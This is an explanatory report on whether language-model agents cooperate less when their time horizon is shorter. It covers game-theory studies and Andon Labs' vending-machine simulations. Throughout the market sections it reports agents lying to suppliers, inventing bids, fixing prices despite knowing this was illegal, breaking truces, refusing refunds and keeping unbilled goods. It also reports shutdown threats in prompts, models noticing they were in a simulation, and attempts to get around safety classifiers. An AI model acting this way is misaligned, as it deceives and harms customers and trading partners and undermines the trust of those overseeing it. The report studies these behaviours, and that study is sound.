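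In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) compared 15 standard preference tests with play in three games that set private gain against a shared good. The tests measured concern for others, equality and the environment, not patience, and they did not consistently predict how the language models played. Behaviour in one game predicted behaviour in another better than the tests did. Their model of play also includes a discount factor and a probability of looking only one step ahead, both estimated from the moves. A buyer could estimate a seller's patience in the same way, from deals in which the seller had to give something up to wait.

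## Do AI agents cooperate less when the future counts for less?

Some language models cooperate far less when an experimenter shortens their horizon, while others hardly change. The evidence comes from repeated games where each player decides whether to accept a loss so that another player gains more. A seller's agent is in a similar position once its buyer has paid. But most of these games involve no promise, so a model that defects half the time in a game wouldn't necessarily break half of its contracts.

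### A discount factor in the prompt

The most direct way to set an agent's horizon is to write it into the instructions. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this in a game played by nine copies of the same model. Whenever two agents meet, one can pay 1 to give the other 5. No two agents meet twice, so the recipient can't repay the donor, but it posts a message about the donor that everyone can read. Agents alternate between the two roles, so a donor with a good reputation can expect to receive 5 at its next meeting. Donating is therefore worthwhile if the discount factor is at least 0.2.

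Zhu and colleagues gave the models a factor of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.99 and told them the game was endless, although it stopped after 36 meetings. In another version, they told the models about the limit. They ran each version five times with each of eight models. The table shows how often donors gave.

| Model | Factor 0.1 | Factor 0.5 | Factor 0.99 | Factor 0.99, known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
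| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 4% | 36% | 69% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 52% | 65% | 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 27% | 90% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24% | 1% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 62% | 60% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% |

DeepSeek with reasoning on and o4-mini behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. At a discount factor of 0.5, DeepSeek correctly calculated in its recorded reasoning that continued cooperation was worth about 2. Paying 1 now to receive 5 at the next meeting is worth 1.5, and repeating that exchange every second meeting forever brings the total to 2. With reasoning off, DeepSeek still gave 27% of the time at a discount factor of 0.1, where giving loses money.

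GPT-4o mini gave almost every time, whatever its prompt said about the future. Llama gave less often when the discount factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5, but its rate varied so much from run to run at 0.1 that the fall may mean little. The average rates for Kimi and Qwen rose with the discount factor. Zhu and colleagues class both as reasoning models, but their "Instruct" label usually marks a version that answers without a long reasoning phase, so they may belong with the chat models.

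When Zhu and colleagues removed the public messages, none of the models they class as reasoning models gave anything, even at a discount factor of 0.99. Giving nothing was the right choice for a selfish agent, since future partners couldn't learn who had been generous.

The prompts also advised the agents to work backward from the last round in a finite game, and to check whether a single deviation would be profitable in an endless one. Without this advice, o4-mini and DeepSeek with reasoning on still gave every time at a factor of 0.99. But Zhu and colleagues tested removing the advice only at 0.99, so it's unclear whether either model would have worked out for itself that giving loses money at 0.1.

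Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested an even shorter horizon. They told agents running on Google's Gemini Pro to maximise the current round's result and ignore later rounds, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. In one game, the agents bid for shares of a fixed resource. In the other, each chose a quantity, and a larger total worsened the price for everyone. The agents settled on the selfish equilibrium in both games. For example, when two agents each value the whole resource at 2, each bids 0.5 at the selfish equilibrium and makes a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each would make 0.9.

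Other agents had to maximize their total over ten rounds, and they approached the cooperative outcome. But their prompt also included an explanation that lower bids would benefit everyone, and instructions to match low bids and punish high ones. With a longer horizon and no such advice, the agents changed their behavior only slowly, and the result depended on their random first moves. The advice may therefore have contributed more to cooperation than the horizon did. Yao and colleagues report few runs and no cooperation rates, so it is hard to say how much more.

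Cooperation in these two games also differs from keeping a deal. The agents are rivals on the same side of a market, and when they cooperate, they gain at the expense of the other side. For example, a seller would not benefit from bidders patient enough to collude.

### A game that might stop at any time

A patient agent also has less reason to cooperate if the relationship is likely to end soon. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) varied this risk in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each tournament began with 24 players, consisting of two copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and ten fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. Every player played every other player, in 276 matches. Successful types then gained copies at the expense of unsuccessful ones, and the new population played again, for five phases in all.

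The prompts stated a 10%, 25% or 75% chance that the match would end after each round. With this game's payoffs, cooperating with an unforgiving partner scores at least as well as defecting if that chance is no higher than 50%. Gemini cooperated in 85% of its moves at 10%, 77% at 25% and only 2% at 75%. GPT-4o mini's rates were 88%, 87% and 96%, so it cooperated most when cooperating had the least benefit. Of the older models, Gemini 1.5 Flash dropped from 63% at 10% to 47% at 25%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed at about 80%.

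Gemini's cooperation collapsed where the theory predicts, but the 2% figure can't be attributed to the horizon alone. By the fourth phase of that tournament, the only players left were 17 copies of Gemini and 7 of a strategy that opens by defecting, so Gemini's opponents gave it a second reason to defect. GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase, so its 96% comes from the first two. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once. Still, GPT-4o mini did not respond to the horizon here or in the donation game, although the two studies used different rules and described the future differently.

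*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) allows a closer comparison with people because it copies a 2005 experiment by the economist Pedro Dal Bó. The experiment separates the effect of a game's length from the effect of uncertainty about when it will end. Some players know they will play exactly one, two or four rounds. Others know only that after each round there is a 0%, 50% or 75% chance of another, which gives the same average lengths. Each player earns 65 points a round if both cooperate and 35 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the cooperator gets 10. If a partner responds to a defection by defecting in every later round, cooperating earns more on average once the chance of another round exceeds about 54%.

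Each session had 24 agents, four from each of six models, and Zheng and colleagues ran two sessions for each kind of ending. The table gives the percentage of moves that were cooperative.

| Ending | People | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 | Claude 3.7, reasoning | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 round | 10 | 22 | 13 | 38 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly 2 rounds | 10 | 38 | 25 | 25 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
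| Exactly 4 rounds | 21 | 47 | 21 | 31 | 41 | 3 | 2 |
| 0% chance of another | 9 | 31 | 3 | 100 | 63 | 3 | 0 |
| 50% chance of another | 27 | 48 | 23 | 100 | 65 | 9 | 2 |
| 75% chance of another | 38 | 37 | 14 | 99 | 66 | 4 | 1 |

People cooperated more as the chance of another round rose. When games averaged four rounds, they cooperated nearly twice as often if the end was uncertain as they did if it was known. The models' average cooperation rate barely changed between a 50% and a 75% chance of another round.

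The two Claude models may be responding to wording when they appear to share people's preference for an uncertain ending. A game with a 0% chance of another round is a one-round game, and people treated the two descriptions as equivalent. Claude 3.5, however, cooperated 38% of the time when told the game had one round and 100% of the time when told there was a 0% chance of another. Averaged over all six models, cooperation doubled from 16% to 33%, but almost all of the increase came from the Claude models, since the other four averaged about 9% both times. Zheng and colleagues suggest that language about the future prompts models to cooperate even when there is no future, and it's hard to see another explanation for Claude 3.5's results.

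Each one-round figure for a model is based on only 32 choices, so o1's 3% represents a single cooperative choice. The prompt also told the models that they were undergraduates in a research project, which may have encouraged them to imitate students instead of maximising their points.

### Seeing the last round coming

A known end date produced the largest change in the donation game. The agents met 36 times either way, but knowing the limit switched DeepSeek with reasoning on from always giving to never giving. Zhu and colleagues found the same effect in a ten-round game in which both partners choose at once. DeepSeek's cooperation fell from 100% to 1% and o4-mini's from 95% to 5%. The coaching matters most for these results, because the prompts told the agents to reason backward from the end and they did.

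Smaller models without coaching didn't cooperate less when the future counted for less. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, in a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round and choose how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so contributing one loses the contributor 0.6 but leaves the group as a whole 0.6 better off. One version of the game lasted exactly ten rounds. In another, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another.

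Only the instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model responded to this difference. It contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 more tokens when the game had no fixed end, depending on how much randomness Teo allowed in its answers. The theory predicts this increase, even though the open-ended game lasts only five rounds on average. Smaller models, and versions without instruction tuning, contributed about the same in both games.

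Yet no model in the study reasoned backward from a fixed end. Even when the prompt announced the final round, the 32-billion-parameter model contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings. In the human experiment that Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens a round. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a typical response to a category of game, such as "ten rounds" or "no fixed end", and keep producing it. A seller's agent that behaved this way would be a little less reliable under any deadline, but no less reliable in the last week than in the first.

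Some newer models don't cooperate in a round they know is the last. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, most of which lasted ten rounds and stated this in the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round 9 and never in round 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro also never cooperated in the last round. Affonso did not vary the length of the games, so the study can't show how a longer horizon would change behavior.

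Claude Opus 4.6 started at nearly 100% cooperation and still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10, the last round, when people typically cooperate 10–20% of the time. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, or may just not be inclined to apply backward induction. Some of Claude's decline was probably a response to its opponents' defections rather than to the deadline. Affonso tested the frontier models against fixed strategies, several of which defect, and Opus 4.6 cooperated after 93% of its opponents' cooperative moves but after only 4.5% of their defections. Its last-round rate against a partner that had always cooperated could therefore be well above 57%. These estimates are rough, because each frontier model played each combination of game and opponent only once.

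For someone choosing a trading partner, the model may matter more than the time horizon, because cooperation varies greatly between models under the same horizon. Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Opus 4.6. GPT-4o mini cooperated 50% of the time, but its successor, GPT-5 Mini, did so only 6% of the time.

Cooperation can also fade before the last round. In one of Yao and colleagues' ten-round quantity games, two agents had settled on the cooperative quantity of 3.75 each before one raised its quantity to 4.5 in round 9. In round 10 the quantity reached 5.25, which is the selfish best response to 4.5. Yao and colleagues model each agent's concern for the other as shrinking in proportion to the rounds remaining. They fitted this model to the agents' moves and recorded reasoning, so it describes these runs better than it predicts new ones.

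### A horizon the players never saw

An agent can respond to a deadline only if it knows or suspects that there is one. This requirement invalidated an earlier result about cooperation. In a study whose first version appeared in March 2026, seven models played 400 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and exchanged messages before each move. The first version described games of 7 to 15 rounds in which the players knew the maximum. In theory, purely selfish players who know the last possible round should defect throughout, so the high cooperation appeared to depart sharply from the theory.

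The researchers later checked their own transcripts and reported in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) that every game had lasted 15 rounds, and that the prompts had shown the current round number but not when the game would end. Cooperation can be rational in a game of unknown length if the players expect it to continue. The models did cooperate 89–95% of the time, but this is not evidence that they would keep cooperating as a known deadline approached.

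Pechon-Elkins and Chun also found a fault that had made cooperation seem to fall over time. They had capped each answer at 1,024 tokens, and when a reasoning model ran out before answering, the software recorded the blank as a defection. This happened in 78% of the moves by Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model whose behavior was described in the first version as "strategic defection timing". Average cooperation appeared to drop to 76% with the blanks included, but it stayed close to 90% through round 15 when they were excluded.

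The two errors had opposite effects. Hiding the deadline made the models look more principled than the evidence warranted, while the blank answers made one model seem to be cheating deliberately when it had run out of room to answer. The second error mistakes incompetence for a lack of incentive, and it is most likely with models that think at length.

### Does reasoning make the horizon matter more?

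Reasoning models seldom cooperate when cooperation loses money. o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning on stopped giving at a discount factor of 0.1 and when the game had a known end, and o1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever cooperated in single-round games. Claude 3.7 was an exception, cooperating in 63% of its moves when there was no chance of another round.

The models differ more when cooperation could raise their scores. DeepSeek and o4-mini cooperated almost fully in the donation game, but o1 and R1 kept defecting in Zheng and colleagues' game even with a 75% chance of another round. Defecting wasn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose a player expects its partner either to cooperate until someone defects or to defect throughout. At a 75% chance of continuing, starting with cooperation gains 55 points on average against the first kind of partner and loses 25 against the second. It therefore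 raises the player's expected score only if the chance of meeting the first kind is at least 31%. The models as a group cooperated 38% of the time, so o1 and R1 could expect similar scores from cooperating and defecting.

In the donation game, by contrast, every agent was a copy of the same model and could read messages praising donors, so each had more reason to expect the others to cooperate.

The results for other models are less orderly. GPT-4o mini is generous at almost any horizon, the small Qwen models hardly react, and Claude 3.5 responds to the way the prompt describes the ending. A buyer who learned that one of these models had a short horizon would have little reason to expect different behavior. But a buyer who learned the same about DeepSeek with reasoning on could have good reason to avoid a model that would otherwise be an excellent partner. If future agents reason more, as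 seems likely, their horizons will probably matter more to the people who deal with them.

That is still a guess about the newest systems, because the most recent models in these experiments, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are older than the ones Andon Labs put in charge of real businesses in late 2026. The experiments also had agents choose between two lettered options, which is a less direct test of reliability than a negotiation in which an agent makes an explicit promise, receives payment and can then profit by backing out.

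### Prompted and trained horizons

Zhu and colleagues put the discount factor in the prompt and told each agent that its sole objective was to maximise its discounted reward. DeepSeek did the calculation and acted on it. This shows that the model can pursue a short-horizon objective when instructed to, but not what horizon it would have if the prompt didn't specify one. When Yao and colleagues left out the number of rounds, their agents wavered unpredictably between short-term and long-term play, in ways that depended heavily on the model.

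Prompted horizons matter in practice because owners write deadlines into their agents' instructions, but they are easy to change. Raising a single number in the prompt from 0.1 to 0.5 took DeepSeek from never giving to giving 80% of the time. A horizon learned in training would be much harder to correct. A model that has learned that only the score at the end of a task counts may act on that in any deal, and its owner would have no line in the prompt to change.

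The prisoner's dilemma is also one of the most studied games in the social sciences, so a model may recognise it and give the textbook answer, which is to cooperate unless the end is known. Teo's results fit this explanation well. DeepSeek's results in the donation game fit it less well, because the prompts described the game as endless at factors of both 0.1 and 0.5, yet the model gave at 0.5 but not at 0.1. But 0.1 is obviously low, so a vague association between low factors and defection would produce the same pattern. A better test would raise the threshold for giving. If a donation gave the recipient 1.5 instead of 5, giving would be worthwhile only at a factor of 0.67 or more, and a model that calculates would stop giving at 0.5.

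All of these experiments changed the prompt or the rules, not the model's weights. The 2020 experiment by Krueger and colleagues did use training to set the horizon, but with far simpler agents, and the result depended on the training method. To test a trained horizon in a language model, a developer could take two copies and reward both for their balance at the end of each task, but also reward one for later orders and penalize it for later complaints. The developer would then give both copies the same prepaid order and the same prompt, with no mention of a scoring date. If one copy delivered less often, the difference in training would be the cause.

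## How have AI agents treated their trading partners in market experiments?

Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation resembles ordinary commerce more than a game with two lettered options does. Its agents haggle with suppliers, answer complaints and make agreements with rivals before a fixed deadline. Some have lied, refused refunds and broken agreements, while others with the same deadline have done much less of this.

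### A year with a vending machine

In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs one vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It finds wholesalers online, orders by email, moves stock from storage into the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on factors such as weather, season, day of the week and price. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

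Andon Labs deliberately made the other parties difficult. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or try a bait-and-switch, deliveries can arrive late, and unhappy customers can demand a refund at any time. The agent therefore has to guard against unreliable partners while deciding how reliable to be itself. In the Arena, a competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but Andon Labs scores each one separately.

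According to the prompt, only the agent's bank balance after one year will count, and unrealized profits won't. This objective is episode-bounded and has no terminal value, and its horizon shrinks from 365 days on the first morning to one day on the last. Stock left in the machine and uncollected coins are worth nothing to the agent on the last night. A $3 refund paid that evening lowers the score by $3, and there is no time left for the customer's goodwill to lead to more sales. The agent's fictional employer, which has machines in various locations, would presumably still want that customer the following week.

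Some Arena prompts add a threat. *Andon Labs*, a third-party summary of the company's role in testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, quotes a prompt in which "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating" after the year, while the others face shutdown. An agent that wants to keep operating then cares what happens after the deadline, and if it expects to win, it may want to keep its customers for a second year. But the ranking still depends on profit at the end of the first year, so refusing a refund on the last day improves its chance of avoiding shutdown. The threat also gives it a reason to hurt a rival even when doing so brings it no extra customers.

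### What the models did in 2026

In February, Futurism covered an Arena test in which Claude Opus 4.6 coordinated prices with its rivals, steered them towards expensive suppliers and took advantage of those that were desperate. An early version of Mythos Preview later went further, turning a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer and threatening to cut off supplies unless it could dictate the competitor's prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that the supplier hadn't billed.

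Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports that the model still joined price cartels, though less often, and that it earned less money.

Claude Fable 5 returned to some of the old behavior in June. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. It was the only model in its five Arena games to propose fixing prices, although Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals. It also skipped a refund because too little time remained for the damage to its reputation to matter, which is almost exactly the end-of-horizon breach the theory describes.

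In July, Andon Labs put Claude Opus 5 in the Arena with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, a Ukrainian account of the same test, reports that Opus then accused Sol of manipulation but said it wouldn't report Sol to management because Sol's conduct was competitive, not fraudulent. Сизов adds that when Opus matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to management and asked for Opus to be fined or disqualified.

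Over six games, Opus broke 11 truces, while one rival broke two and the other broke one. Opus paid $8.54 in refunds, while Sol paid $655 and finished first. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) adds that Opus invented supplier bids. Opus also recognized that coordinating prices might violate the Sherman Act, the American law against price fixing, but coordinated them anyway.

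By September, GPT-6 Astra led the solo leaderboard without ever lying. All three models covered in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discounted price it had requested and been refused. The new supplier matched that price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged. It also said it had dealt with that distributor for months, when it had been about three weeks.

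Grok 4.7 asked one wholesaler to match a price of $2.45. Two steps later, it told another supplier that the wholesaler charged $2.45, when the real price was $2.55. Grok also wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and it refused most refund requests.

GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it hadn't been charged for and sold stock it had promised to pull from sale. Of these actions, selling that stock is the most like failing to ship the circuit boards, because the agent broke a promise that would have cost money to keep.

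Andon Labs tries not to count mistakes as lies, since models often misremember prices. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window (the text it can draw on at that moment) or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. The reasoning is stronger evidence, because a model can overlook a figure in its context window.

### The same deadline, different conduct

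Every model was given the same one-year horizon, so the stated horizon can't explain why Sol paid about 77 times as much in refunds as Opus 5. It also can't explain why Opus 5 took part in price fixing in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and always decided against it. Developers may have given the models different values, or the models may have estimated the risk of punishment differently. The models may also have learned different horizons in training, which would affect how much the stated horizon influenced them.

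The horizon could still matter a great deal. An experiment that gives every agent the same deadline can show that agents differ, but measuring the deadline's effect requires varying it.

The theory of slow detection predicts that an agent that is honest only because it fears later penalties will cheat when the deadline is closer than the penalty. Opus 5.5 gave its false soda price on day 6 and its invented price history on day 200, and Grok gave its false quote on day 303. Andon Labs picked these examples to illustrate deception, so they don't show how often it happened at each stage of the year. But they do show that the models didn't need an approaching deadline to lie.

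An agent has an incentive to invent a quote at any horizon if the supplier can't check it. It may also have an incentive to refuse refunds at any horizon. Andon Labs' list of what affects sales doesn't include the agent's treatment of past customers, although the list may be incomplete. If refusals don't reduce later sales, even an agent with a ten-year objective would raise its balance by refusing every refund. Opus 5's refunds came to about $1.42 per simulated year, which looks much more like a year-round policy of refusing refunds than a change in December.

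Fable 5's skipped refund is better evidence for the effect of a deadline, because the model gave the deadline as its reason. But Andon Labs also found that Fable rationalized misbehavior more than any other model it had tested. In another case, Fable reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway", which doesn't depend on how much time is left. Without a deadline, Fable might still have found a reason to keep the refund money.

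The broken truces are harder to explain by the deadline. Suppose three machines sell 30 bottles a day between them. At the agreed price of $2.15, each machine sells ten and earns $6.50. If one drops its price to $2.14 and takes every sale for a day, it earns $19.20, a gain of $12.70. If the others respond with a price war that lowers the price to $1.60, each machine earns $1 a day, $5.50 less than under the truce. The price war wipes out the gain by its third day, so breaking the truce pays only in the last three days of the year.

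But if the rivals only match the price of $2.14, as Opus did, the agent loses ten cents a day and stays ahead for four months. It could therefore break a truce in late summer and still come out ahead. The rivals' response matters at least as much as the time left.

### Whom does a broken truce hurt?

When a price-fixing truce collapses, a tourist buying water pays less, although in Sol's case the saving was one cent. The rival that kept to the agreement loses sales. Opus 5's 11 broken truces are therefore a warning to firms considering a joint venture with it, but they don't measure harm to the public. Customers can learn more from the refused refunds, and suppliers from the invented bids.

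Opus 5.5 never joined a cartel, so it had no truces to break. Customers benefit from that, but it still refused refunds and lied to its suppliers. A single reliability score would have to average over partners whose interests conflict, and a model could improve its score by keeping an illegal agreement. Patience also makes such agreements easier to keep, so lengthening an agent's horizon might benefit its rivals at its customers' expense.

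Reliability also depends on the share of its truces an agent breaks, not just the number. An agent that makes 20 truces and breaks 11 is more reliable than one that makes two and breaks both. Opus 5 made many agreements, so it had more opportunities to break them.

### Did the misconduct pay?

The top-scoring model didn't lie, so lying wasn't necessary for a high score. The table gives average balances from solo runs, but some of the conduct was observed in the Arena, where the same models competed against rivals.

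| Model | Average solo balance | Conduct toward partners |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, paid almost no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Broke its own price truce, paid $655 in refunds |
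| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |

Refusing refunds can't have earned Sol much. Its $655 over six games is about $109 a year, roughly 1% of what it made in a solo year. Andon Labs saw the same pattern in an earlier contest, where GPT-5.5 made more money than Opus 4.7 even though GPT-5.5 refunded every customer who asked and Opus 4.7 refunded none.

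TechRepublic presents Opus 5's $11,182 as the result of a competition, but Andon Labs lists it as the solo score. Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol when each ran alone and finished behind it when they shared a location. This reversal is weak evidence that the broken truces hurt Opus 5, because the solo scores differ by less than $1,600 and the leaderboard gives a margin of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5 and $1,300 for Sol.

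At least one lie to a supplier worked. Opus 5.5 cited a false price of $1.00 and the supplier matched it, which saved the agent 35 cents a soda, or $350 on a thousand. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model caught lying to suppliers. It earned 50% more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and won three of its four Arena games. Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 and earned less.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of lying, because the models also differ in skill. Opus 5.5 stopped forming cartels and made about $1,900 less than Opus 5, but both scores come from solo runs, with no rivals to collude with. Running the same model with and without a firm rule against lying would measure how much it earns by lying. Without such a test, the safest conclusion is that the models earned very little by refusing refunds and may have earned more by lying to suppliers.

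### Trading once, for colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents in a much friendlier setting. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded for them in a one-week market with a budget of $100 each. The agents couldn't consult anyone once trading started. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

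These agents had a week, compared with a year for the vending agents, yet the problem Anthropic found was unequal bargaining, and it doesn't mention any broken deals. This doesn't show that short horizons are harmless, because the agents only agreed the terms and people delivered the goods. No agent could take the money and keep the snowboard. The owners' long relationships protected the deals whatever the agents' horizons were, because an employee who kept an item after being paid for it would have had to face the buyer at work. One participant asked Claude to be nice because the other traders were coworkers.

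The unequal bargaining came from a difference in competence. Anthropic secretly ran three more copies of the market, and in two of them each participant had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price in the market was $12. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

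People didn't notice the difference between Haiku's deals and Opus's, rating them 4.06 and 4.05 on a scale where 4 means a deal was fair to both sides. An agent can therefore cost its owner money even when every promise in the market is kept, and a satisfaction survey wouldn't reveal it. Telling agents to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on what they sold or the prices they got.

One agent also made a false statement when it had nothing to gain. While arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, it said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. A longer time horizon would not prevent this kind of falsehood.

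In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, employees at six offices each gave away a book, and agents swapped the books on their behalf. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mainly because the agents knew too little about what people wanted to read. When Anthropic re-ran each trading floor dozens of times, the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did, as it had in Project Deal.

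An agent in Project Swap has one book to swap and no later trade to protect, so in theory its horizon is as short as possible. But it never holds a partner's payment while still owing something in return. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether agents keep promises when breaking them would benefit them, though it is good evidence about whether they can represent people.

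### Would they treat real customers this way?

Some of the vending agents knew they were in a simulation where nobody would get hurt. Fable 5 called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later fixed prices in the same run. If it refused to pay because it believed its customers were imaginary, it might treat real ones better. But a model that suspects a test could equally behave better than usual, and would then treat real customers worse. Even when a transcript shows that a model noticed the simulation, it can't show what the model would have done otherwise.

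Opus 5 looked better in other tests. Anthropic called it the company's most aligned model to date on an automated behavioral audit, in the same month that Andon Labs watched it break truces. Anthropic's monitoring of the model's internal use also found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of cases. Such attempts are a different kind of misconduct from refusing a refund, so Anthropic's findings and Andon Labs' can both be right. A model may behave well at most work but ruthlessly when its prompt makes money the only goal. In MMM-Bench, which used real businesses, Fable 5.2 refused even to enter a false birth date on a form, but that was a later model under different rules.

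The Arena also had hardly any enforcement. Agents could write to management, but according to Сизов's account of the July test, management always replied that it had received the report and might or might not act on it, and it never intervened. In real markets, a customer who doesn't get a refund can dispute the card payment or leave a bad review, and cartel members can be prosecuted. Little restrained the Arena's agents except their own values and their rivals' reactions, so the results don't forecast how agents would behave in a policed market.

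Enforcement may affect some models more than others. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that Fable's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act, not how much harm it does. If so, better monitoring would improve its conduct whether its deadline was a week or a decade away.

The results also come from few runs, with four games behind the September Arena results and five behind Fable's. Andon Labs ran 24 more business simulations to check whether Fable was more inclined to form cartels. Fable formed them in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models had the same tendency, a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in ten. Fable also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude, but its rate of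 coordination per email was also more than double that of Opus 4.8.

The gap between $8.54 and $655 in refunds is too wide to dismiss in the same way. The evidence from the truces is less certain, because truces within the same game aren't independent. Once one agent cheats, the others have good reason to cheat too.

### Changing only the end date

An experiment that kept the market the same and changed only what the agent knows about the end would settle how much the deadline matters, but nobody seems to have run one. The market would need a delayed consequence. Suppose customers who are refused a refund tell their friends, and sales fall two weeks later by more than the refund would have cost. An agent that cares only about its balance should then pay refunds until about day 351, two weeks before the end, and refuse them afterwards.

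| Version | What the prompt tells the agent | Refunds from an agent that only wants money |
|---|---|---|
| Known end | The business closes after day 365 | Paid until the last two weeks |
| Random end | Each night there is a 1 in 365 chance that the business closes | Paid throughout |
| Hidden end | Nothing about when the business closes | Depends on when the agent expects it to close |
| No end | The business has no closing date, and long-run profit counts | Paid throughout |

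The most useful comparison is between runs that end on a known date and runs that end at random. Both last about a year on average, but an agent facing a random end never knows when it is in the last two weeks, when refusing a refund is safe. If refunds drop sharply late in the year only when the agent knows the date, the deadline is the cause. If they drop at the same point in both versions, the agent is probably losing track of its business after thousands of messages, which is a failure of competence. An agent that refuses refunds from the first day either doesn't expect the consequences or doesn't care about them. An agent that pays refunds to the end of every run is following something other than its score.

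The researchers should compare conduct on the same days, not final balances, because randomly ended runs differ in length. Only about 38% of those runs would reach day 352, so observing that fortnight 20 times would take about 52 runs. At the fees Andon Labs reports, a year-long run costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. The 20 runs with a known end and the 52 with a random one would cost about $7,500 with Sol and $58,000 with Astra.

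Each version should come in at least two phrasings, because Zheng and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 cooperated far more when a prompt described a single round as a zero chance of another round. A nightly draw might also convince a model that it was in a test, since real businesses don't close by lottery. The prompt could instead describe a landlord who can end the lease without notice, which would keep the same odds and sound more natural.

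The version that hides the closing date needs an extra check, because an agent that isn't told the date may assume one. The researchers could search the agent's notes for a date, or ask copies of the model at several points during the run how long they expect the business to last. An agent that expects to close at the end of the calendar year would behave like one with a known deadline, and averaging its results with the others would hide the effect.

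The same design would work for truces in the Arena, but the experimenters would also have to decide which agents to tell the closing date. If all the agents know it, each may break a truce early because it expects the others to do so. Telling only one agent would show whether it waits until the last few days to break the truce, and whether the others had any warning.

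## What does safety gain from short horizons, and what does it lose?

Buyers and lenders have good reason to want agents with long horizons, but some AI safety researchers have wanted short ones, because the plans they fear most would take a long time to succeed.

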